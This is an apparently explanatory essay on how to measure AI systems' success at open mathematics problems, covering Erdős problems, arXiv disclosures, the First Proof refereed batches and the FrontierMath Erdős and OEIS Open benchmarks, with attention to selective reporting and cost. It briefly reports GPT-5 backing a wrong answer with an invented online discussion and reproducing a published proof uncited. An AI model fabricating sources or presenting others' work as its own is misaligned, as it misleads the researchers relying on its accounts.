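The success rate depends on which solutions count as successes. Suppose people have tried 600 problems, and reviewers have accepted nine solutions, marked 15 as already known and left 50 claimed solutions unreviewed. The success rate is 1.5% if only accepted solutions count and 4% if known ones count too. If all 50 unreviewed solutions turned out to be correct and new, the rate would be 9.8%, excluding the known ones.

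Tao (2026) welcomed the database in the 17 January post where he described the bias against reporting negative results. He put the true success rate of AI tools on the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". Because more than 600 problems were open, he thought this rate was enough to produce an impressive number of contributions. But nearly all the contributions were on problems at the easy end, and he saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach. Google DeepMind's screening of 700 problems a month earlier had given similar figures.

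The Decoder's short article *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported both the correction, that the success rate is low, and Neel Somani's use of the model to solve Problem 281. Tao called that solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem.

A voluntary database doesn't eliminate selective reporting. Someone who gets nothing from a model after ten minutes may not bother to submit the failure, which would make the recorded success rate too high. People may also post proofs on Bloom's forum instead, where more specialists will see them, which would make the rate too low. The total number of submissions doesn't show which effect is larger.

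The 1–2% rate is out of date. It mostly measures GPT-5.2 Pro, which had made most of the attempts in the database as of April 2026. Mathematicians had by then begun to publish results obtained with later models, and the generations since have been far stronger. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 hard Erdős problems that were open in August have since been solved. This shows how quickly a judgement about which problems are out of reach can go out of date, but the 25% isn't a success rate for AI, because it includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, after any number of attempts.

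Tao repeated the 1–2% figure in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that AI can work at such scale that "you just pick the winners". He also knew of three attempts to run leading models on every Erdős problem at once. These had produced minor observations and some forgotten solutions, but no new solution by AI alone. If each attempt covered about 600 open problems, there were about 1,800 failures. By the 3/n rule, the average chance of success on the remaining problems was then probably below about 0.2% per attempt, though this limit is rough because similar models tend to fail on the same problems. Earlier successes had already removed the easiest problems from the list. Most listeners could not have known about these three sweeps if Tao hadn't mentioned them.

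### 510 resolved problems out of 717

Papers are a larger source of data. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 mathematics submissions made between 1 March and 20 August 2026 to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before refereeing. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each paper and fill in a questionnaire about how the authors said they had used AI. The model had to support its answers about AI use with word-for-word quotations. Volunteers had not yet finished checking a sample of the answers by hand.

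In total, 3,575 papers disclosed some use of AI. In 1,712 of these, AI contributed to the mathematics itself, for example by constructing or formalising a proof. Such papers rose from 1.4% of submissions in March to 14.1% in August. Some of this rise may reflect authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI.

The 1,712 papers yielded 717 records of named open problems. The model labelled 510 of them, or 71%, as fully resolved (329 conjectures proved and 181 disproved). It labelled another 93 as partially resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear. Jin and colleagues present these as claims made in papers, not as a count of problems that AI has solved. Nobody checked the proofs for the study, and the labels follow the papers' own descriptions.

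The 71% would be a very misleading estimate of how often AI succeeds, because people write papers mainly when they have something to report. Suppose mathematicians used AI on 25,500 open problems and resolved 510, a success rate of 2%. If about 0.8% of the 24,990 failures still led to a paper that discussed the problem, the study would find about 207 unresolved problems beside the 510 resolved ones, and the resolved share would be 71%. Suppose instead that they tried 2,550 problems and resolved 510, a success rate of 20%. If about 10% of the failures led to a paper, the share would again be 71%. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from the papers alone, or rule out a true rate of 0.2%.

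The 207 unresolved records aren't a sample of failed attempts either, because a paper can discuss a conjecture without its authors having asked an AI system to prove it. They may have proved a related result or formalised the statement instead. If each of the 1,712 papers had discussed one more named conjecture and left it open, the resolved share would have fallen from 71% to 21% without any change in what AI could do.

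A count of resolved records also differs from a count of newly solved problems. Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest problems in their data that have a known date and a claimed full resolution. The first is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and the list also includes Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, from the 1950s. The AI tools named for these two entries are used to write Lean proofs, so the papers probably formalise old theorems. Borsuk's problem, about cutting a shape into pieces of smaller diameter, is listed as "disproved". Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai had disproved the conjecture in high dimensions in 1993, so the new paper presumably settles a lower dimension.

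One paper accounts for three of the 50 entries. One is the Erdős primitive set conjecture, which Jared Duker Lichtman, a co-author of the paper, had already proved in 2022. Two other papers account for two entries on the sum-product conjecture, which says roughly that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. Both are marked "disproved", but Quanta Magazine reports that the counterexample uses real numbers and that the conjecture for whole numbers remains open. These examples don't give an error rate for all 510 records, because the oldest problems are the most likely to include old theorems and long-running partial results.

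AI's part in a resolved problem can also be small. The group of 1,712 includes any paper for which AI did at least one of several kinds of mathematical work, so the main idea may have come from the human authors. The questionnaire asked separately whether AI had played a critical role in resolving each problem, but the 71% covers all the records, whatever the answer.

Of the 2,764 people who wrote these papers, 84% appear on only one. Few mathematicians write more than a paper or two in six months, so this is at most weak evidence that many people each tried several problems and wrote up only the one that worked. The study is strong evidence that AI has spread quickly through mathematics and that people are using it on real open problems, but it doesn't show how many problems they tried.

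### "Open" problems with published solutions

Even a complete list of attempts would give a misleading success rate if some of the problems it listed as open already had solutions. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 problems that Bloom's site listed as open and told it to search the internet for solutions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) says the idea came from Problem 339, which Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations. People had been discussing the problem on the site's forum, and GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first try from only a screenshot of the problem's page. According to Scientific American, the two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

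These searches took considerable mathematical skill. The solution to Problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it relied on an earlier paper in German. The standard published review of the 1961 paper doesn't mention it. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general result in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. GPT-5 had to identify what each paper proved, which an ordinary search engine couldn't do. But a system that is good at finding forgotten proofs may be much worse at inventing new ones, and Bloom's site changes a problem from open to solved whether the proof was found or invented.

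A small share of problems mislabelled as open can account for most of a system's apparent success rate. Suppose 60 of 600 problems listed as open have forgotten solutions, and a system finds half of those solutions and solves 1% of the other 540 problems. It will resolve about 35 problems, or 6% of the list, but only about five of the solutions will be new.

After the October searches, Bloom, Tao and others also began to post negative results, reporting that GPT-5 and other models had searched for a solution to a problem and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call this kind of report a "soft certificate" that the solution probably isn't in print. Such reports reduce the error but can't remove it, because a search can miss an existing paper.

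The same collection includes a case in which a model probably reproduced a published proof without citing it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many parity checks (linear conditions) a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. The code has to avoid patterns that come from groups of points in a network of n points. GPT-5 first asserted that the answer was about n, supporting this with faulty arguments and an online discussion that it had made up. When the researchers challenged this, it gave an elegant proof that at least about n/2 conditions are needed. They then found a construction showing that n/2 was enough.

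The researchers were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's. GPT-5 Pro found his paper in a new query, but the researchers ran that query only after they knew the paper existed. If they had published a little sooner, the proof would have looked like an original contribution by AI to a question they had wondered about for years.

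A search of research journals would not have found every earlier solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős Problem 397, one of the problems GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January, was also a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kevin Barreto, who had to withdraw his claim to a first on Problem 333, wrote that he had made such a mistake twice and asked the site's users to search the literature more carefully.

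*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems with a companion set of recently solved ones, had the same difficulty as Bloom's site. After several reviews of the list, a problem taken from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of questions in group theory, still had to be removed because the answer was already in the literature. One version of Vaught's conjecture, a well-known problem in logic, was also rejected because it followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra assumption of set theory.

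### Problems that few people had tried

A problem with no earlier solution may also have stayed open because hardly anyone worked on it. Tao told Patel that almost all of the roughly 50 Erdős problems solved with AI by then had "basically no literature". Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually and written nothing down. The solution typically combined an obscure technique with another known result. Problem 728, which Barreto and Liam Price solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in January, was of this kind. Nobody could find an earlier proof, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes it as a minor problem that was solved with known methods.

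Human failures go unreported too, so when a problem has no literature, an outsider often can't tell whether 20 good mathematicians tried it and failed or nobody was interested in it. The same is true of newly posed problems. Of the 329 records for which Jin and colleagues could identify a year, 36 were for problems posed in 2026.

If successes are concentrated on neglected problems, the average success rate doesn't apply to anyone's favourite problem. Suppose 100 of 600 open problems are neglected, and a system solves 10% of those but only 0.2% of the rest. It will solve about 11 problems, or 1.8%, and ten of them will be neglected ones. Tao predicted that mathematicians who tried AI on their own favourite problems would again see a success rate of 1–2%. That was probably too high for the models of early 2026, because other people tend to have tried those problems too.

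## Expert-refereed tests on unpublished problems

If an organiser picks the problems, runs every AI system and publishes every answer, the denominator of the success rate is fixed before the first attempt. First Proof worked this way in its second batch, in June 2026, and again in October. Each batch used ten solved but unpublished problems, so the exact answers could not have been in any system's training data. Nature described the June test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

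In the first batch, in February, participants ran their own systems and nobody formally graded the results. For the second, Abouzaid and colleagues made each team hand over its code, then started every system themselves on a rented server. Each system got the ten problems and 24 hours, with no further human input. The teams had to agree in advance that First Proof could publish all the outputs, logs and code, so none could withdraw a bad result.

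OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a one-paragraph prompt. The other three entrants were harnesses from universities. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Momus, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had one attempt at each problem with no limit on tokens, so the attempts differed greatly in size. On Problem 3, ChatGPT's attempt cost $16 and ProofCouncil's cost $712.

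### Results by problem and by system

The referees saw each answer under a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and didn't know which system had written it. An answer passed if the editors, after reading the referees' reports, judged that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | minor | minor | minor | reject |
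| 2, discrete geometry | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3, discrete probability | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4, metric geometry | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5, random differential equations | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6, lattice theory | no answer | flawless | flawless | reject |
| 7, combinatorial topology | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8, matroids | reject | major | reject | reject |
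| 9, algebraic combinatorics | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | major | reject | major | reject |
| **Passed** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cost** | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |
| **Cost per pass** | $531 | $960 | $23 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. This figure applies to someone who can run all four systems and tell which answers are correct. The best single system passed on six problems. Of the 39 answers from all four systems, 17 (44%) passed.

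Together the four systems solved seven problems, only one more than the best system solved alone, because they tended to succeed on the same problems. If their successes had been independent, at rates of 60%, 50%, 50% and 10%, the chance that at least one system solved a given problem would have been 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 91%, and together they would have solved about nine. Three of the four shared a base model, so it isn't surprising that they shared its weaknesses.

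Problem 6 accounts for the whole gap between ProofCouncil and ChatGPT. ProofCouncil produced no answer to it because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness stopped. ChatGPT's passing answer came from a separate retry. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed too, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. ProofCouncil's score is therefore six out of ten if the missing answer counts as a failure, six out of nine if the problem is excluded, and seven out of ten if we assume a retry would have worked. The first score is the most straightforward, although it is a little unfair to ProofCouncil because ChatGPT got a retry.

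The threshold for passing also affects the counts. Abouzaid and colleagues told the referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 passed even though parts of it followed an earlier paper by the problem's author line by line, without citing it. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected a human submission at once for this. If only essentially flawless answers counted, five of the 39 (13%) would have passed, covering three problems.

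Whether Problem 3 was solved is a matter of judgement. The task was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted sums of coin flips always holds. The contributors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10^(−46), and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil did not prove it for their range, but proved it for other values, including a family that appeared to be new, and found counterexamples above 1/3. The referees judged this correct and novel and passed it. A stricter reader could say that nobody has solved the problem, which would reduce ProofCouncil's score to five and the combined score to six.

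Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best system's score at six or seven and ChatGPT's at four to five. It gives ranges because some answers were close to the border between minor and major revisions.

### What the failures cost

Because the failures are on record, readers can include them when calculating the cost of a success. ProofCouncil's six passing answers cost an average of $207 each. Its three failed answers cost $1,945 in total, 61% of its bill, and including them raises the cost per pass to $531.

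The failures were expensive partly because a harness keeps running when it is stuck. ProofCouncil solved Problem 9 for $36, but its failed attempt at Problem 4 cost $951. ChatGPT did not keep running in this way, and its failures cost about as much as its successes.

ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT did not, but it cost $3,186 in total, enough for ChatGPT to attempt the whole list about 27 times. Nobody knows how many problems ChatGPT would have solved at least once in those attempts, or whether it could have identified its correct answers. So the test shows that ProofCouncil improved on a single call to its base model, but not that it was the best use of the money.

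These costs leave out the refereeing. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days, which comes to 60 working days for 39 answers. At a hypothetical $500 a day, their time would have cost $30,000, more than three times the four systems' combined cost of $9,116. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that one of the main findings for Mohammed Abouzaid, an editor of the project, was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

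### Screening the problems on other models

Publishing every outcome prevents reporting bias, but the organisers still had to choose the problems, and they wanted ones that no standard method or closely related published proof would settle. In April the contributors gave their candidate problems to versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems on the final list.

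This kind of screening lowers the scores of the screened models and of similar models. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem in one half of the candidates and a 10% chance of solving each problem in the other half. Its expected success rate on all the candidates is 45%. If the organisers let it try each problem once and drop the ones it solves, most of the easier problems disappear, and its expected success rate on the remaining problems falls to about 23%.

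In the real test the effect was probably much smaller, because the organisers discarded only two problems at this stage. One reduced immediately to a known result, and the answer to the other followed quickly from a paper that a model had found. If both had been kept and every system except Momus had solved them, ProofCouncil would have scored eight out of 12 (67%) instead of 60%, and ChatGPT seven out of 12 (58%) instead of 50%. Gilbert puts the number of early candidates at about 20 in *First Proof, Second Proof*, a behind-the-scenes account. The organisers chose the final ten for balance across fields, places and difficulty, and kept a smaller set for an informal public experiment.

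The screening did not affect the entrants equally. Momus was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems. GPT-5.5 Pro, the main model behind the other three, was not used in the screening because OpenAI did not offer it with a guarantee against storing the problems. Timeouts or a similar fault also corrupted at least four of Momus's calls. Its score of one out of ten is therefore weak evidence about Gemini's mathematical ability.

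### Short proofs with known answers

Every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, whereas an open problem may have no short proof, or the conjecture may be false. Four of the ten problems also included the statement to prove. On Problems 1 and 8, which were yes-or-no questions, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer. A success rate on this list therefore probably overstates how well the same systems would do on open problems of similar interest. However, the organisers asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, so the rate may understate how often a system can prove the routine lemmas that mathematicians need every week.

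The time contributors had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Problem 7 had taken its contributors three or four hours, and all four systems solved it. But Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians several months, and two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. No system solved Problem 10, which its contributor thought a strong graduate student could do in two or three weeks. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from the published literature but not necessarily harder, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's report.

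Problem 2 supports her explanation. It is a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years until Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, proved it in a paper published in 2025. He expected that someone who didn't know his proof might need years to solve the problem, but that a good graduate student who knew it could adapt it fairly quickly. All three successful systems adapted it. So most of the solution to an unpublished problem can already be in print. Leaving out Problem 2 lowers the share of answers that passed only from 44% to 40%, so it doesn't explain the overall result, but similar help from the literature may have contributed to other passes. The referees of Problem 1 pointed to several papers with closely related arguments that two of the systems had failed to cite.

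### Which systems took part

First Proof tested only systems built on models available to the public. This rule let it publish everything needed to repeat the runs, but kept out the strongest unreleased models. It excluded Google's Aletheia, for example, as 王 reports. In February, according to Scientific American, the companies' internal efforts had far outperformed their public models. The June scores therefore measure the AI that mathematicians could buy at the time, and unreleased systems may have been able to do more.

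Entry was also voluntary, and only OpenAI and the three academic groups agreed to the rules. A company that expects an embarrassing score can stay away, just as it can keep a failed attempt private, and readers can't tell whether that was the reason. A milder concern is that First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't use them to pay its editors or directors, and it barred contributors from working for AI companies during the project.

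### How much ten problems can show

If the ten problems were a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, ProofCouncil's six successes would give a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for its true success rate. ChatGPT's five would give an interval of 19% to 81%. The two intervals overlap so much that the scores alone can't show which system was better.

The same system might also have scored differently on a second run. First Proof ran each system only once, so it couldn't distinguish problems a system solves every time from those it solved by luck.

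Testing more problems would narrow the interval. With 60 successes out of 100, it would run from 50% to 70%, but at three referees per problem the organisers would need 300 specialists. Adding problems would not correct for how they were chosen. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, and these ten problems came from mathematicians, mostly in the United States, whom the organisers had approached.

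### The third batch, October 2026

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the latest result, describes proofs of up to 12 pages and separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for 24 hours each with no human input, and 30 reviewers graded the anonymised answers the following week.

ProofCouncil returned with GPT-6 Astra as its main model and Claude and Gemini as supporting models. OpenAI's entry was a direct test of Astra. Anthropic provided Siege, a harness that runs on Claude Opus 5.5. MerLean, another independent harness, used OpenAI models, and Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

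First Proof (2026) reports nine correct answers out of ten for ProofCouncil and seven for Astra. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the other results from the same referees: four for MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize. An answer counted as correct if the referees' average correctness score was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

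| Count | Second batch, June | Third batch, October |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved by at least one system | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Problems solved by the best single system | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Problems solved by OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct answers among all those submitted | 17 of 39 (44%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |

The 10 out of 10 depends on Astra's answer to a problem about geodesic boundaries, which scored 0.67. This was the only problem ProofCouncil failed, and it solved three others that Astra did not. The failure is odd because ProofCouncil is a harness built on Astra, which could solve the problem in one call. A second run of each might have reversed their results on this problem.

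The last row depends heavily on who entered. Without Humanize's ten wrong answers, 66% of the October submissions would have been correct. Without Momus, the weakest entrant in June, the figure for the second batch would be 55%. Weak entrants lower the share of correct submissions but cannot lower the number of problems that at least one system has solved.

### Credit for not answering

The October scoring deducted marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. If a right answer scores 1, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering raises a system's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The test therefore measures how well a system judges its own work as well as its ability to find proofs.

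Siege declined five of the ten problems, according to Jiang and colleagues. It answered three correctly, which is 60% of those it submitted and 30% of the full list. A referee would prefer Siege to a system that solved three problems but also submitted seven wrong proofs. A mathematician who needs a particular lemma cares more about the 30%. Readers can calculate both rates when the organisers fix the list of problems. If Anthropic had run the same system privately and published only the submitted answers, readers could have calculated only the 60% rate.

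### Comparing the two batches

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in June. This agrees with the earlier verdicts for OpenAI, but it implies a June score of seven for ProofCouncil, which has six passes in the published verdicts. The organisers may have credited ProofCouncil with Problem 6, the one it lost to server errors.

Even the larger gain, from six to nine, could be luck. If both versions had a 75% chance of solving each problem, their combined rate over the two batches, the new one would solve at least three more than the old one about 10% of the time. The problems were also different, and the longer page limit may have made the October list harder. Results elsewhere show that the models had improved by then, but two sets of ten problems can't measure by how much.

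The fall in cost is clearer. Astra's ten answers cost $36, or about $5 per correct answer, compared with $117, or about $23 per correct answer, for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888, or $210 per correct answer. It solved a net two more problems than Astra but cost $1,852 more. First Proof's organisers worry that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

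Ten problems are enough to establish that Humanize performed worse than Astra. If the two were equally able, all seven of their correct answers would have come from Astra only about once in 650 times. Humanize's score of zero also puts an upper limit of 26% on its success rate, by the formula for a run of failures. The reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, even though it cost about $2,000 to run. First Proof concludes that open-weight models lag further behind in research mathematics than in general tests, but this conclusion rests on one model in one harness, so some of the gap may be due to the harness.

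Even correct answers had faults in citation and exposition. Reviewers considered the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. A count of correct proofs therefore includes some that a mathematician would have to rewrite before publishing.

### Once the answers are public

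Each batch can be used only once for this kind of test, because First Proof publishes the solutions with the results. Other teams can still try the problems afterwards, but they usually choose the budget and grade the answers themselves.

Jiang and colleagues, a UCLA team that includes several developers of the Moonshot Harness, tested a new system called Ansatz on the second and third batches. They report passes on all ten problems of the second batch, where Moonshot had passed on five. Ansatz's own model-based verifier accepted full solutions to nine, and the team counted a partial answer to Problem 3 as the tenth pass. On the third batch, the verifier accepted solutions to the same nine problems that ProofCouncil had solved. Some of the runs continued past their original time limit. The team says that no expert has graded the third-batch answers and that its counts can't be compared with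 the referees' scores.

One of their experiments shows how much the choice of verifier can matter. The agents in a version of Ansatz reviewed their own intermediate claims and rejected three out of 831. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, including one that a supposedly solved problem depended on. That lowered this version's score on the second batch from seven to six before any mathematician had read a proof.

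First Proof plans a fourth batch for January 2027, with ten new problems and separate tests for open-weight and frontier systems.

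## Machine-checked benchmarks of open problems under a fixed budget

First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade each batch of ten problems, and it could use only problems that somebody had already solved. If an AI system has to write its proof in Lean, a computer can grade it, and organisers can test many systems on problems nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark of this kind, FrontierMath Erdős, for the research group Epoch AI, using 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A system gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture. The attempt ends when the checker accepts a proof, or when the system has spent $300 on computing or worked for 72 hours.

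Bloom picked conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He also tried to make sure that solving one would not immediately solve another. The exception is the problem of colouring the plane, which appears as three conjectures, one each for five, six and seven colours. OpenAI's October proof that five colours are not enough therefore settles one of the 68.

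The model works inside a published harness with Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It has no internet access or human help.

### Two conjectures out of 68

In the first results, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

One of Astra's two results, on Problem 126, concerns how many primes divide at least one sum of two different numbers from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán showed in 1934 that this count is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

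The other result, on Problem 74, is about infinite graphs, which are networks of infinitely many points joined by edges. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if deleting very few edges made any finite piece of it bipartite. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are enough for the whole graph if the number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the piece.

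Astra succeeded on two of the 68 conjectures, or 2.9%. If the 68 were a random sample from a larger pool of similar conjectures, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate on that pool would be 0.4% to 10%. A model with no successes could still have a rate of up to about 4%. The ranges overlap, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is the better model. If two successes fell at random among five equally able models, the same model would get both one time in five.

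Repeated attempts give stronger evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom later had Astra try Problem 74 five more times and Problem 126 three more times, and it succeeded every time for less than $300. A model with a 70% chance of solving each problem would fail on both only 9% of the time, yet all four other models failed on both. Astra is clearly better than they are on at least these two conjectures.

The repeats also suggest that another run on the same list would give Astra the same score, since it never resolved any other conjecture for less than $300. The interval of 0.4% to 10% is wide because of uncertainty about how Astra would do on other problems, not because its results on these 68 vary much from run to run.

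### A success that did not count

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because the solution had cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices during the run, so the harness measured spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and the attempts that the harness recorded as reaching $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and accepted only solutions that had cost $300 or less.

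Problem 1, which dates from 1931, was also the most famous of the three. It asks how large the numbers in a set must be if no two of its subsets have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest of any n such numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that no fixed fraction works. Counting this result would have raised Astra's score from 2.9% to 4.4%.

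The correction was fair because the limit was set before the run and applied to every attempt. It could only remove successes, since an attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the correction was imperfect. When Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 still available, and Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown the correct balance. They kept the run anyway and reported the excluded result so that readers can calculate the score without the correction. Epoch AI's benchmark page now applies the same rule to any model whose prices are unpublished at the time of testing.

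The error also affects the cost of the run. Adamczewski and Bloom put it at roughly $20,000, which is 68 attempts at $300 each. But the 65 attempts that ran out of budget cost $545 to $572 each, so the computing for the run must have cost about $37,000.

### The five winning runs and the other $218,000

After the benchmark run, the same version of Astra made many more attempts, often with larger budgets and sometimes with a different agent setup. Across all its attempts, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

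| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sets with distinct subset sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74, nearly bipartite graphs | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, primes dividing pairwise sums | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548, trees inside graphs with many edges | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, graphs that avoid a given bipartite graph | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

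Astra's full set of attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five significant open problems it settled, one of them 95 years old. That is nearly 140 times the cost of the cheapest successful run for each problem, which together took about 100 hours and cost $1,586, or $317 per problem. An announcement could have reported only those five runs, and everything in it would have been true, including that Lean had checked every proof.

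Quoting the cheapest run understates the cost even for a problem that Astra always solves. The six successes on Problem 74 cost $159 on average, more than three times as much as the cheapest of them. All 14 successful runs in the table cost about $4,600 combined, or 2% of the total, and nearly all the rest was spent on attempts that produced no proof.

Most of those attempts were on conjectures that Astra never resolved. It completed two to five attempts on each of 56 of them, and all 172 attempts failed. By the 3/n rule, the average chance of success per attempt was probably below about 1.7%, although the true limit is somewhat higher because the 56 exclude the conjectures that Astra resolved. At 1.7%, one more attempt on each of the 56 would solve about one of them on average.

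Announcing the five solutions would also hide how inconsistently Astra found some of them. It solved Problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. If its chance of solving each is one in three per attempt, it would miss both 44% of the time with one attempt at each, and would miss a given one 30% of the time even with three attempts. Some of the 56 may therefore be problems that Astra can solve but was unlucky with.

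Pooling these attempts gives a misleading single-attempt rate. If the seven conjectures not yet mentioned each had one completed attempt, Astra succeeded in 14 of 199, or 7%. That is more than twice its benchmark score, partly because the budgets were larger and partly because ten of the 199 attempts were on the two conjectures it always solved. Giving each conjecture equal weight lowers the rate to 4.7%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) twice warns readers not to treat the additional attempts as a score and describes breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon".

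Counting successful runs would also overstate the mathematics produced. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of Problem 74 contained three different arguments, that the four proofs of Problem 126 also contained three, and that the two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same. The fourteen successes thus amount to about nine arguments for five results. Still, the variety of arguments suggests that Astra's perfect record on two of the problems didn't depend on finding one particular idea.

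### Less-studied conjectures

The success rate is much higher on conjectures that have attracted less attention. *OEIS Open* applies nearly the same method to the 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. With one attempt and $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Google DeepMind's more elaborate agent had earlier resolved 44 of the same conjectures. With $200 each on a random subset of 100, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol 43. Both models scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős with a larger budget.

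The models proved a 2025 conjecture that if you divide each of 1², 2², ..., n² by n, the remainders add up to at most (n² − 1)/2. The proof cost $86. The models also disproved conjectures by finding counterexamples too large for a person to come across by chance, such as n = 550,172 for Zhi-Wei Sun's 2013 conjecture. Sun proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures. For 47% of the 492, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references, so there may have been few earlier attempts to solve many of them.

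*OEIS Open* gives the average cost of a successful attempt by Opus 4.8 as $10. If the 345 failures each used their full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture. The gap between $10 and $127 is smaller than for the Erdős problems because Opus failed less often. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending, which is more useful to know for someone who wants a particular conjecture settled. On that pattern, a model that scores 30% at $50 would score about 20% at $5 and 40% at $500.

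The larger list makes comparisons between models more precise, but some scores are still too close to separate. The 95% interval for a score of 44 out of 100 is 34% to 54%, so Fable's lead of one over Sol could easily be due to chance. A count of machine-checked proofs can also depend slightly on the checker. When Adamczewski re-examined Opus's submissions with Comparator, the checker later used for FrontierMath Erdős, the number accepted fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that the first checker had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

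### Rediscovering recent solutions

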